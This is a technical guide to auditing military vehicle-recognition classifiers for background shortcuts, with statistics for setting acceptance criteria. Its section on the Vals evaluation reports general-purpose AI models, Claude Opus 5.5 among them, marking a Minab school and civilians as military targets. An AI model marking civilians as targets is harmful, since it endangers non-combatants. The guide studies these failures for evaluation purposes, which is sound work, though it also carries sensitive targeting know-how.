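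Test sets should show vehicles such as tractors and ambulances on firing ranges as well as in farmyards. A classifier that relies on background can easily label a tractor in a farmyard correctly, because the setting favours the right answer, "unknown". For an ambulance built on an armoured personnel carrier, the correct label may be the carrier's type, provided that somebody then checks the vehicle's protected status.

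ATRNet-STAR's civilian vehicles could serve as hard negatives for a radar classifier trained on MSTAR, but the auditor should first reduce the images to MSTAR's resolution, or the classifier could reject them for their sharpness alone. The two datasets would still differ in terrain and radar, so correctly rejecting these vehicles would be weaker evidence than correctly separating tractors from tanks imaged side by side.

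A detector also needs a test on land with no targets. The US military's Project Maven uses AI to find objects in drone and satellite pictures. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, reports that Maven was still making ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after its deployment in Ukraine. At that rate, a search of 100 square kilometres would produce 1,000 false detections. If the area contained 20 tanks and the software found them all, only about 2% of its detections would be tanks. A test on chips can't measure how often a detector finds targets on empty land, because every chip contains a vehicle.

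The same review says that Maven's algorithms performed poorly on Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. This isn't a sign of a shortcut, because the turret is a permitted cue and a network that uses it properly should classify with less confidence when it is missing. It may not even be a bad result, since destroying a wreck usually gains nothing. The decision criteria have to specify beforehand whether the right label for such a vehicle is "T-72", "wreck" or "unknown".

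A good decoy can fool a classifier that uses only permitted cues, so the auditor should keep decoy results separate from the main score. Decoys are still useful for finding shortcuts, because a crew can move an inflatable tank between the range and the farmyard much more easily than a real one. If the classifier's label for the decoy changes with the ground, the classifier is using the ground as a cue. The test set should also include a separate condition for camouflaged vehicles. A Ukrainian weapon maker told Air Force Times that autonomous targeting works in large offensives where targets "are not camouflaged", but many vehicles in that war are.

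### A change of scene in ATRNet-STAR

The best public measurement of how the background affects a network in new places comes from Shaya. Shaya repeated the background and vehicle controls, with the same 80-pixel square, on the official split that trains networks on two scenes and tests them on the other three (factory, city and woodland).

| What the network saw | Accuracy on training scenes | Accuracy on new scenes |
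|---|---|---|
| Whole chip | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle square only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Position of the square only | 6.9% | 5.2% |

On new scenes, the background is barely more informative than the position of the square. Removing the background from both training and test images raises accuracy by 8 points, so its presence was reducing the whole-chip network's accuracy.

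The surroundings don't explain most of the loss, however. When the scene changed, the whole-chip network lost 74 points and the vehicle-only network lost 64. By this measure, the surroundings account for about 10 of the 74 points, or 14%. The true share is probably higher, because most of the typical vehicle square is ground. But the vehicle-only network was right only 31% of the time in the new scene, which makes it useless for targeting. The result therefore doesn't support the idea that removing the background would solve the problem.

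Much of the remaining loss may come from changes in the vehicles' own radar images. Liu and colleagues show that a building's shadow can weaken a vehicle's echo. Trees cause layover, in which echoes from their tops land on the vehicle in the image. Shaya's results fit this explanation. Hiding the surroundings gained 8.6 points in the factory and 8.0 in the city, but only 3.9 in the woodland, where the trees would also interfere inside the square.

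The size of the drop is uncertain. The 96.8% comes from testing on the tenth of the training chips that Shaya held back. If Shaya picked those chips individually, nearly every one had a near-duplicate in another polarization among the chips used for training, and the true accuracy on familiar scenes is lower than 96.8%. The sandstone images also show each vehicle type in only 96 different views (12 directions, four depression angles and two frequency bands).

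The split changes the viewing angles and radar bands as well as the scene. The radar imaged vehicles every 5 degrees in the city and every 30 degrees elsewhere, so many city chips show vehicles from directions that are missing from training. The city images also use only one of the two bands. These differences can't matter much, because the factory images have the same spacing and bands as the training scenes, and the whole-chip network scored only 23.9% on them.

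Details of training also affect the score. Liu and colleagues' ConvNeXt scored 4.2% in the woodland, while Shaya's scored 20.0%. An auditor should therefore test the exact network that the developer intends to deliver, since a published result for the same design may be very different.

### Missing angles and incomplete libraries

If a developer adds training images from a second viewing angle and accuracy rises, the cause could be the new angle or the extra images. Shaya avoided this ambiguity by giving every network 230 chips per vehicle type, divided equally among its training angles. There were 14 possible sets of training angles, and Shaya tested each network at all the angles outside its training set.

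Networks trained at a single angle scored 83% to 89% when tested at that angle. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Having more training angles didn't help. At a 15-degree gap, the average was 57.9% with one training angle, 57.5% with two and 56.3% with three. For a test at 45 degrees, a network trained only at 30 degrees scored 71.0%. Adding 60-degree images left this almost unchanged at 71.3%, and adding 15-degree images as well lowered it to 66.6%, because they replaced more useful ones. Extra angles might help if the total number of training images were larger, but Shaya didn't test this.

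Scores varied widely around the averages. At a 15-degree gap, they ranged from 36.7% to 72.5%, and the steepest angle was by far the hardest. An auditor should report accuracy at each test angle separately, perhaps by plotting it against the distance from the training conditions, as MIT Lincoln Laboratory recommends. A good network's accuracy should fall slowly as that distance grows.

These drops could occur without any shortcut, since a steeper view changes the vehicle's echoes and shadow. Shaya's next experiment provides better evidence of a shortcut. It simulates a reference library that contains most vehicles at the test angle but lacks a few. All 40 types had training chips at a first angle, but only 30 also had them at the test angle. Shaya rotated the groups so that each type lacked test-angle chips once.

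| Training angle and test angle | Accuracy when no type has chips at the test angle | Accuracy on missing types when 30 others have them | Missing types' chips labelled as one of the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 45 degrees | 71.0% | 68.6% | 26.4% |
| 15 and 45 degrees | 41.0% | 28.7% | 68.7% |
| 15 and 60 degrees | 22.4% | 9.0% | 89.5% |

The missing types had 230 chips at the first angle in both arrangements, so the drop in their accuracy from 22.4% to 9.0% came from what the network had learned about other vehicles. Shaya attributes the drop to the network treating a steep view itself as a clue that the vehicle is one of the types seen from that angle. The network predicted one of those 30 types 89.5% of the time, compared with 75% for uniform guessing.

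MSTAR's gaps at steep angles could have the same effect, and so could a military collection that showed tanks from every angle but a civilian lorry from only one. The classifier would then tend to label the lorry as a tank in images taken from a new angle. This error would be hard to detect from the average score. In the last row of the table, the network was right on 68.6% of chips of the 30 complete types, and its accuracy over all 40 types would be about 54%.

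The auditor should collect test images for every empty cell in the table of classes and angles, and count the labels the classifier assigns them. Shaya also suggests a safeguard for use in the field. The software has access to the angle of each image, so it can refer the image to an analyst whenever a candidate class has no training images near that angle.

### Reports from military systems

The most cited military example is a test of an experimental target recognition program, which Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described in December 2021. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program first received data from a sensor viewing a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from another sensor viewing several missiles from almost directly above, and was right "maybe about 25 percent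 of the time". Simpson said the program's estimate of its own accuracy was 90%.

The 90% was therefore the program's own estimate, and the article gives no figure for its accuracy before the change. Later accounts confuse the details. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting*, for example, refers to a surface-to-air missile and a "90% confidence interval", which is a statistical range rather than an estimate of accuracy. Defense One mentions surface-to-air missiles only in a general remark about how hard it is to get pictures of them.

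The story is good evidence that a military classifier can be confidently wrong in new conditions. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so it is hard to tell what caused the errors. The article also doesn't give the number of test images.

Project Maven's published figures have similar limits. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the US 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time and could drop to 30% on a snowy day. *Point, click, destroy* says that models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Reliance on the background is a plausible explanation, but jungle also hides people, and their clothes and the light may have differed.

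It is often unclear what reported percentages measure. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) says that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong in its first deployment, in Somalia. Yet Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats an early report of about 80% accuracy a week after combat trials began. Both could be true. A detector that finds 80 of 100 vehicles and also reports 100 things that aren't vehicles has found 80% of the vehicles, but only 44% of its detections are right.

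The name "Maven" also causes confusion. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes the recognition algorithms from the Maven Smart System, a software platform that combines their output with many other sources. An algorithm's accuracy on tanks and the rate at which soldiers using the platform pick the right target are different measures.

Most of the Maven figures published in 2026 describe events from earlier years, and newer programmes have released even less. ExecutiveGov reports that the US Army trains its aided target recognition software on images from a range of environments and plans a live flight test at Yuma, in the Arizona desert, but it gives no accuracy figures. That test would provide little evidence of how the software performs in snow or jungle.

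### Finding the cause of a drop

Maven's reported trouble with snow could have several causes. Snow may cover the tank, falling snow may blur the picture, or the network may have learned that tanks stand on brown ground. Only the last is a shortcut. The remedies differ, because training on more varied backgrounds won't help if snow hides the tank.

The auditor can first ask trained people to identify the vehicles in the same images. If their accuracy falls by as much as the network's, the images may not contain enough information. This comparison is less useful for radar, because a network may use details that people can't see. For radar, the auditor can train a second network on images from the new condition, with the background hidden and the flights kept separate. If the second network does well on vehicles from the new condition, the images contain enough information and the original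 network failed to use it.

The kind of error also helps identify the cause. If a network confuses vehicles at random in the snow, noise or hidden parts are likely causes. If it labels nearly everything on snow as the one vehicle it saw on snow in training, it is probably using the ground, which a conflict set or a background swap can confirm.

### Simulated and generated test images

Moving tanks between ranges is expensive and auditors can't control the weather, so they may want to simulate or generate whole test sets as well as edit single images. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a review by Dutch and Swedish defence researchers, recommends using synthetic images to probe models by changing one factor at a time. It notes that this use has been studied much less than training on synthetic images, and warns that the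 reliability of the conclusions depends on the quality of the simulation.

In *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?*, Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026) compared four systems for finding road debris, using 76 real drone pictures and 200 generated ones. All four did worse on the generated pictures, and one system's false alarms rose from 1.9 to 10.2 per picture. But the systems ranked in the same order on both sets, and the best one stayed first in all 10,000 random resamplings of each set.

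They also tested four vehicle detectors on 1,610 real pictures and 446 generated ones. This time every detector did better on the generated pictures, and the ranking changed.

| Detector | Score on real pictures | Score on generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 20.5 | 26.4 |
| RF-DETR | 19.1 | 39.1 |
| YOLO11m | 19.0 | 31.4 |
| YOLOv8m | 18.3 | 31.2 |

The detector that came first on real pictures came last on generated ones. The scores on real pictures are close together, and Zhi and colleagues didn't calculate their uncertainty, so the original order may be partly luck. Still, RF-DETR scored twice as high on the generated pictures as on the real ones. The generated pictures also had few small objects. Zhi and colleagues compared them with real pictures of similar scenes, counting an object as small if it was below the size that a quarter of the real objects fell under. In three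 of the five kinds of scene, about 1% or fewer of the generated objects were that small. They don't claim that this caused the change in ranking, but a military test with too few distant vehicles would be too easy.

A synthetic test set can look realistic and match the averages of real data without representing real conditions. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) notes that there is no standard benchmark for whether synthetic data represent reality, and that two data sets can have similar summary statistics and very different contents. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) found that a classifier could tell much of the output of four recent image generators from real photographs, but that a model's error on generated images still roughly indicated its error on real ones.

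A more useful check is whether the classifier behaves the same way on real and generated images. The auditor picks a change for which real images exist, such as grass to sand, and generates images of both conditions. If the classifier loses 20 points on the real images and 18 on the generated ones, there is some reason to trust the same generator for grass to snow. A loss of only 5 points on the generated images would not justify that trust. Zhi and colleagues' protocol adds two good rules. They fix all classifier settings before the comparison, and they count a result as preserved only if the 95% intervals for the real and generated differences both exclude zero in the same direction. By that standard, only three of the six pairwise comparisons in the debris test were preserved, and the other three were unresolved.

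The auditor can also check a generated conflict set by running it on two networks, a normal one and one with a planted background shortcut. If the results don't distinguish the two networks, the set won't reveal a real shortcut either.

Some performance measures differ more than others between real and generated images. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) tested one disease classifier on real and generated scans. A measure of how well its scores ranked sick patients above healthy ones differed by less than 1%, but measures that depend on a cut-off, such as precision, differed by 1.8 to 3.5 points. The auditor should therefore use real images to set the cut-off for "unknown".

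All the cells of a conflict set should come from the same source. If the images of tanks on the range are real and those of trucks are generated, the classifier may tell them apart by traces the generator leaves, a shortcut introduced by the test itself.

### When developers have seen the test set

A test set becomes less reliable with repeated use, even if no developer trains on it. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a network, all with a true accuracy of 80%, and the auditor scores them on the same 1,000 images. Chance alone moves each score by about 1.3 points. If the versions make independent errors, the highest score will average about 82.4%. On a conflict set of 100 images, it would average about 87.5%. Versions of one network usually share many errors, which shrinks the effect, but the developer will still tend to keep a version that scored well by chance.

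MIT Lincoln Laboratory advises evaluators to treat test data as used once a developer has received them, and to bring a completely new set to the next milestone. Evaluators can make a set last longer by running the delivered classifier themselves without sharing the images. They can also give the developer unlabeled images and score the returned predictions, but the developer could then study or label the images.

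A test condition, like a test image, becomes less useful once the developer trains on it. If an auditor reports that a classifier fails in snow, a sensible developer will collect snowy images and train on them. The classifier may improve, but new snowy images will no longer test how it handles unfamiliar conditions. The auditor should hold back at least one site and one season, and avoid telling the developer which ones.

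## Auditing pretrained and general-purpose models

Developers usually start with a network that someone else has pretrained and fine-tune it, training it further on their own pictures. An armed force could instead skip the fine-tuning and send its pictures to a general-purpose model that answers questions about images, such as Claude or GPT-6. In both cases, the model may have learned a shortcut from images that the auditor has never seen.

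Without the pretraining images, the auditor can't count how often each vehicle appears with each kind of ground. The auditor also can't be sure that a test set is new to the model. MSTAR has been public since the 1990s, so developers who gathered whatever radar images they could find may have included its test chips in the pretraining data. The auditor should ask for a list of pretraining sources and give the most weight to results on images taken after the developers finished the model.

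### Which tests remain possible

Which tests an auditor can run depends on what the supplier provides. With full access to the weights, the auditor can retrain the network and calculate gradients. A sealed program may return only a score for each class, and a chatbot may return only text.

| Test | Full access | Scores only | Text answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on backgrounds alone | Yes | No | No |
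| Gradient-based attribution maps and TCAV | Yes | No | No |
| Random-mask maps (RISE) | Yes | Yes | Roughly, with many more questions |
| Hiding regions and swapping backgrounds | Yes | Yes | Yes, by counting changed answers |
| Conflict sets | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Text answers don't show effects that are too small to change the label. If hiding the grass lowers the score for "tank" from 0.95 to 0.55, the model still answers "tank". A chatbot can also give different answers to the same question, so the auditor has to repeat each question and report how often each answer appears. With 32 repeats, a rate near 50% is uncertain by about 17 percentage points either way. Reducing that to 5 points takes about 384 repeats.

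### A network pretrained on radar images

It seems reasonable to expect a network pretrained on radar to rely more on vehicles than one pretrained on photographs. Shaya tested this with SARATR-X, which was pretrained on about 180,000 unlabelled SAR images using masked image modelling, a method that hides parts of each image and trains the network to fill them in. Shaya fine-tuned SARATR-X and ConvNeXt-Small, which was pretrained on photographs, on the same chips and repeated the background and vehicle controls.

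| Test | SARATR-X | ConvNeXt-Small |
|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, whole chip | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| MSTAR, background only | 79.2% | 73.3% |
| ATRNet-STAR, whole chip | 91.3% | 90.8% |
| ATRNet-STAR, background only | 67.5% | 63.3% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes, whole chip | 16.8% | 22.8% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes, vehicle square only | 26.1% | 30.8% |

The two networks did about equally well on whole chips, but SARATR-X was 4 to 6 points more accurate on backgrounds alone, in all three training runs on both benchmarks. Shaya suggests, without having tested it, that filling in missing parts of radar images teaches a network to model terrain and clutter texture, the information that separates the classes within one collection.

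Shaya concludes that SARATR-X relies on the background more than ConvNeXt does, but the background-only scores show only that SARATR-X is better at extracting the class from the background. A copy of SARATR-X trained on whole chips may use the background no more than ConvNeXt does. On new scenes, removing the background helped both networks by similar amounts, 9.3 points for SARATR-X and 8.0 for ConvNeXt. Swapping the backgrounds shown to the two whole-chip networks would compare their reliance on the background more directly.

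The ranking on new scenes is also unreliable. In the official benchmark, SARATR-X led by 19.5% to 16.5%. Shaya attributes the reversal to differences in training, and notes that the study covers only one radar-pretrained model with one training recipe, on chips enlarged from 128 to 224 pixels. Neither set of results is evidence that pretraining on radar solves the problem of new scenes.

### Shortcuts inherited from captions

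Image-text models learn from captioned images. The best-known design, CLIP, has one network that turns an image into a list of numbers and another that turns a caption into a list of the same length. Training makes the two lists similar when the image and caption belong together. To classify an image, the software compares its list with those of captions such as "a photo of a tank" and "a photo of a truck" and picks the closest.

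Captions don't describe everything in a picture. *SAGE* (2025) gives the example of "a photo of a landbird", which doesn't mention the land behind the bird. If most pictures with that caption show land, the model may link the words to the land as well as to the bird. It will then make mistakes on pictures where the two don't appear together, such as a water bird on land.

A toy example shows how this could affect vehicles. Suppose *u* and *v* each have three numbers, for armour, truck features and mud, and their similarity is the sum of the products. The caption "tank" has become (0.8, 0, 0.6) because most tanks in the training pictures stood in mud, while "truck" is (0, 1, 0). A picture of a truck that appears small in a muddy field might give (0, 0.4, 0.92), which scores 0.4 for "truck" and 0.55 for "tank", so the model classifies it as a tank. If both captions mention the mud and "truck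 in mud" is (0, 0.8, 0.6), the truck caption scores 0.87 and the model classifies the picture correctly. An auditor with access only to scores can add the same background to every caption and count how many classifications change.

A low score on images with unusual backgrounds isn't enough to show that a model relies on the background. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), which tested 18 versions of CLIP, criticises an earlier benchmark that sorted animal pictures into "easy" and "hard" sets by CLIP's own accuracy. A picture may be hard because of its background or because two species look alike. Similarly, a model that labels a T-62 in snow as a T-72 may have been misled by the snow or by the resemblance between the tanks. To address this problem, the paper uses COVAR, a set of pictures that varies the visual factors in a controlled way.

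*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 1,364 questions covering 124 kinds of spurious correlation and tested 15 models that answer in words. The best scored 37.1%. Fine-tuning on examples of spurious correlations raised accuracy to 78.4%, which suggests that models can learn to ignore misleading cues to some extent. The drop in accuracy when a cue is present is better evidence of reliance on it than the 37.1% score alone, since questions can also be hard for other reasons.

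Questions can contain shortcuts too. *PragMatch* (2026) describes an experiment by Chi and colleagues in which image-text models answered questions about diagrams better than chance with the diagram removed, so something in the wording must have helped. An auditor with access only to a model's text answers can run the same control by asking "Which Russian tank is this?" with a blank picture. If the model usually answers "T-72", which is a sensible guess, a correct "T-72" on a real picture is weak evidence that it recognised anything.

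None of these civilian results measures the error rate on military images. Radar images may be even harder. In early tests on MSTAR, Shaya found that features from CLIP and SARCLIP, a radar version of CLIP, both with frozen weights, performed much worse than fine-tuned networks.

### The Vals evaluation

In November 2026 Vals, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models, published a test of general-purpose models on military pictures. Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov tested 14 models, which came from eight companies according to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, a syndicated Bloomberg story.

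The first part used a virtual battlefield resembling eastern Ukraine. According to Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, the researchers built 3D scenes with about 200 camera views from attack, bomber and reconnaissance drones, then used an image model to make them realistic. In nearly 400 simulations, they asked models to mark military targets in pictures that contained civilians.

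In the second part, models were asked whether people were visible and, if they said yes, were shown the same place after a simulated strike. Most models kept answering. This part tested whether a model would stop helping. It has little bearing on shortcuts, because "yes, there are people" was a correct answer.

The third part used real satellite images of Minab, in southern Iran, taken in 2024 and 2025. A wall there separates the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school from a Revolutionary Guards compound. A US strike hit the school on 28 February 2026. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) gives Iran's count of at least 168 dead, mostly schoolchildren. Vals asked each model 32 times to identify military targets. The researchers counted the school as marked if a box covered the building or a point fell inside its outline, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's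 Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*.

The table combines figures from Albeu and NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* for six of the models.

| Model | Drone scenes: marked at least one target | Minab: marked the school |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 79% | 34% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 36% | 41% |
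| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6% | 0% |

The 69% for Opus 5.5 represents 22 of 32 trials, with a 95% confidence interval from about 50% to 84%. Zero out of 32 is compatible with a true rate of up to 11%. Both intervals cover only the variation between repeated answers about one school, so they can't be used to estimate the rates for other schools.

Anthropic told Bloomberg that the examples were "very clearly" against its rules, that it bans users who do this, and that it was already developing more safeguards. It also said the test assessed image recognition rather than competence in any real military operation. OpenAI said it prohibits such uses and is adding safeguards for drones. Google said its models aren't designed or intended for these purposes. xAI and DeepSeek didn't respond.

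The evaluation doesn't explain the real strike. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, cites reports that internal US investigations blamed outdated data for the school being identified as part of a military base. Vals used commercial models, not the versions that companies supply to governments, and left out the legal checks and human review used in real targeting.

Jaff and Ozerov also consider these models too slow to guide an attack drone in real time. They worry more that someone will use the models to label large amounts of video and then train a small classifier on the labels. That classifier would inherit the larger model's mistakes. An auditor who examined only the small classifier's training set might find that every ambulance had been labeled wrongly, with high confidence and in the same way each time.

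### Why a model might mark the school

Vals measured whether models agreed to pick targets but did not measure whether the picks were correct. The drone figures therefore count picks of real military vehicles together with picks of ambulances and civilians. In the Minab images, picking the school is a known error, but it has several possible causes.

The model may have misidentified the building, since a long flat-roofed school can look like a barracks from above. It may have recognised a school, or failed to identify the building, and labelled it military because of the compound next door, which would be a shortcut under the earlier cue list. Or the question may have led it to mark something, since a request to identify the military targets implies that there are some, and Vals sometimes limited the answer to three.

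The three OpenAI models Vals tested marked the school in 0% of trials in the ordinary condition, but in 28% to 41% when Vals described the task differently and used the same images. The 0% is therefore poor evidence that they recognised a school. CNews' *ИИ-модели OpenAI, Anthropic и Google при тестировании наводили дроны на скорую* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models usually returned empty lists or refused in the ordinary condition, which would keep them from marking a school whether or not they recognised it.

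Willingness to answer doesn't fully explain the differences between the models, because Kimi and DeepSeek marked targets in the drone scenes slightly more often than Opus 5.5 but marked the school about half as often. Opus 5.5 may be worse at recognising the school, more influenced by the compound, or more inclined to mark many buildings in satellite images. To rule out the last possibility, Vals would need to report how often each model marked ordinary houses nearby. It would also help to know which buildings in the compound were really military, but Human Rights Watch (2026) found that the use of the compound's different sections wasn't immediately apparent.

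### Removing the compound from the picture

Paired image edits could distinguish between these causes. The auditor leaves the school, its playground and the wall unchanged, and replaces the compound with housing from elsewhere in the same satellite image. In two more versions, the auditor replaces the school with an ordinary house, once with the compound present and once without it. The table lists the answers expected if only one cause applies.

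| Version of the image | School looks military | Nearness to the compound | Question demands targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| School beside compound | Often marked | Often marked | Sometimes marked |
| School beside housing | Often marked | Seldom marked | Often marked |
| House beside compound | Seldom marked | Often marked | Sometimes marked |
| House beside housing | Seldom marked | Seldom marked | Often marked |

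The last column shows why the auditor can't rely on Vals' question alone. Once the compound is removed, only civilian buildings are left, so a model that tends to mark something in every image could mark the school more often. The auditor should therefore also outline one building and ask whether it is military, civilian or impossible to tell. The auditor should count refusals separately, because a refusal is not a correct identification.

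An error may also require two causes together. If a model labels the building military only when it is a school and the compound is next to it, the compound may be making an ambiguous roof look like a barracks.

Editing leaves traces, so the image that keeps the compound needs an edit too, such as replacing an equally large block of houses with other houses. Suppose a model calls the school "military" in 22 of 32 answers (69%) when it is beside the compound and in 6 of 32 (19%) when it is beside housing. Chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in 1,000. The compound would account for 50 of the 69 percentage points. If the model also called the house beside housing "military" only once, most of the 6 "military" answers for the school beside housing would probably be due to the school's appearance.

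A model might also recognise Minab from the worldwide news coverage of the strike and avoid the school for that reason alone. The auditor should ask each model, in a separate conversation, where the picture was taken. The auditor should also repeat the experiment with pictures of several dozen less famous schools, some beside military sites and some not.

Vals' drone scenes would suit this method even better than the satellite images. The researchers built the scenes in 3D, so they know what every object is and could render the same ambulance beside soldiers, beside civilians and alone. They would have to check that the image model used to add realism hadn't also altered the ambulance.

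## Turning test results into a decision to accept, restrict or reject

An audit might find that swapping the background changes 8% of a classifier's answers, that its attribution maps look sensible, and that its accuracy drops in snow. A commander who needs the classifier could accept these results while a military lawyer considers them a failure. To avoid this argument, they should agree before testing on which results would lead them to accept, restrict or reject the classifier.

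### Writing the criteria before the test

Each decision criterion needs a quantity to measure, a subgroup of images to measure it on, a limit, a confidence level, and a consequence if the classifier misses the limit. The table gives example criteria for a classifier that names vehicles for an analyst. Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any subgroup. The numbers are only illustrations, because the right limits depend on what happens after a wrong answer.

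| Quantity | Measured on | Limit | Confidence level | If the classifier misses the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate under background swap | Clearly visible vehicles, each class separately | At most 5% | Upper 95% bound | Retrain |
| Worst-group accuracy | Every pairing of class and ground in the statement of purpose | At least 85% | Lower 95% bound | Remove that class or ground from the permitted uses |
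| False-alarm rate | Civilian vehicles in farmyards and on firing ranges | At most 2% | Upper 95% bound | Reject for targeting |
| Miss rate | Military vehicles on every listed ground | At most 10% | Upper 95% bound | Use only where an analyst also searches the whole scene |
| Overconfidence (average confidence minus accuracy) | A site held out from training | At most 5 points | Upper 95% bound | Hide the confidence figure and base no automatic decision on it |

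A criterion also has to be testable. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns about requirements such as "detects targets as well as humans". This wording doesn't specify whether the comparison is with the best human or the average one, or with their peak or usual performance.

The auditor should list the groups for worst-group accuracy in advance and plan enough images for each. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate in each of 20 groups, and the auditor tests 50 images per group. The lowest of the 20 scores will average about 81.5% by chance, so the classifier will seem to have a weak group when it has none. To meet the sample limit with 95% confidence, the classifier must get at least 47 of a group's 50 images right, and a classifier that is truly 90% accurate does so only a quarter of the time. A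 real audit would need several hundred images per group.

Requiring a classifier to meet all five criteria makes good classifiers more likely to fail, though it does not help bad ones pass. If a good classifier has a 90% chance of meeting each criterion and the tests are independent, it has only a 59% chance of meeting all five.

### What a count of errors can establish

A classifier that makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials may still have a true error rate above zero. The upper 95% bound is the error rate *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

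(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 0.99%, or about 1%.

For any test with no failures, 3 divided by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer.

A test that allows no errors is hard to pass, even for a classifier that is better than required. If the test is meant to rule out an error rate of 1%, a classifier with a true error rate of 0.5% would get through 300 trials without a mistake only 22% of the time. A test of 2,000 trials that allows up to 12 errors also establishes a bound of about 1%, and the same classifier would pass it 79% of the time.

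When there are some errors, the auditor can calculate an interval. For an observed error rate *p* in *n* trials, the Wilson interval is

[ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Twelve errors in 200 trials is an observed rate of 6%, and the interval runs from 3.5% to 10.2%. If auditors repeated such tests many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

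This result meets a limit of 12% and fails a limit of 3%. With a limit of 5% it is unresolved, because the true rate could be above or below the limit. With a limit of 10%, the decision depends on the kind of bound used. The top of the two-sided interval is just above the limit, but an exact one-sided 95% bound is about 9.6%, just below it. The criteria therefore have to specify the kind of bound before the test, so that nobody can choose the decision by choosing the bound after seeing the result.

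If a result is unresolved, the auditor may want more images, but should fix the number in advance. An auditor who keeps adding images until the classifier passes will pass some classifiers by luck.

### Many frames of a few vehicles

These calculations assume independent trials, and successive frames of one vehicle are far from independent. The intraclass correlation ρ measures how alike the results are within a vehicle. It is 0 if two frames of the same vehicle are no more likely to give the same result than frames of different vehicles, and 1 if all the frames of a vehicle give the same result. With *N* frames in total and *m* frames of each vehicle, the effective number of independent images is

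*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

For 1,000 frames of 20 vehicles, *m* is 50. If ρ is 0.5, the effective number is 1,000 / 25.5, or about 39. If a classifier made no mistakes on these frames, its error rate would seem to be below 0.3%, but the upper bound for 39 independent images is 7.4%.

Filming the same vehicles for longer hardly helps. Even with unlimited frames, 20 vehicles provide at most 20/0.5 = 40 independent images. Spreading the 1,000 frames over 40 vehicles would provide about 77. By the same formula, the 3,203 chips in the standard MSTAR test, which show 14 vehicles, would be equivalent to about 28 independent images.

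The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption. A test with no errors can't be used to estimate it because all the results are the same, but the auditor can estimate it from an earlier test that produced some errors. When there are enough vehicles, a simpler method is to resample whole vehicles at random, recalculate the error rate each time and see how much it varies.

To establish that the false-alarm rate is below 2%, auditors need 149 independent images of civilian vehicles with no false alarms. If images of the same vehicle have a correlation of 0.5, they need at least 75 different vehicles, however long they film each one.

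### Rare targets and the two kinds of error

Most vehicles in a populated area are civilian, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alerts than correct ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 vehicles are military, and a classifier detects 95% of those and raises a false alarm for 2% of the others. It would produce about 10 correct alerts and 20 false ones. If it has also learned to associate farmyards with military vehicles, and this raises the false-alarm rate to 10%, it would produce about 99 false alerts.

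| | Without the shortcut | With the farmyard shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| False alerts | 19.8 | 99 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 32% | 9% |
| Overall accuracy | 98% | 90% |
| Share of alerts correct in a test with equal numbers of each | 98% | 90% |

The last row shows how misleading a balanced test set can be. If an auditor tested 500 military and 500 civilian vehicles, 90% of the alerts would be correct even with the shortcut. In an area with fewer targets, the false-alarm rate would stay the same if the civilian vehicles and their surroundings were similar, but the share of correct alerts would fall. For half the alerts to be correct in this example, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.96%.

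Overall accuracy is even less useful here, since a classifier that called every vehicle civilian would score 99%. The Department of Defense makes the same point with the example of a program that always predicts no terrorist attack, which would be 99.99999% accurate but useless.

False alarms and misses need separate limits because they harm different people. A false alarm may lead to an attack on a farmer, while a miss may leave a tank free to attack soldiers. Raising the score needed for an alert reduces false alarms but increases misses, so a developer who has to limit only one kind of error can do so by allowing more of the other.

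Combined scores hide the trade-off between false alarms and missed vehicles. The F1 score, for example, is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision (the share of alerts that are correct) and *R* is recall (the share of military vehicles detected). A classifier with 95% precision and 60% recall scores 0.74, and so does one with 60% precision and 95% recall. In a test set with 100 military vehicles, the first would find 60 and raise about 3 false alarms, while the second would find 95 and raise about 63.

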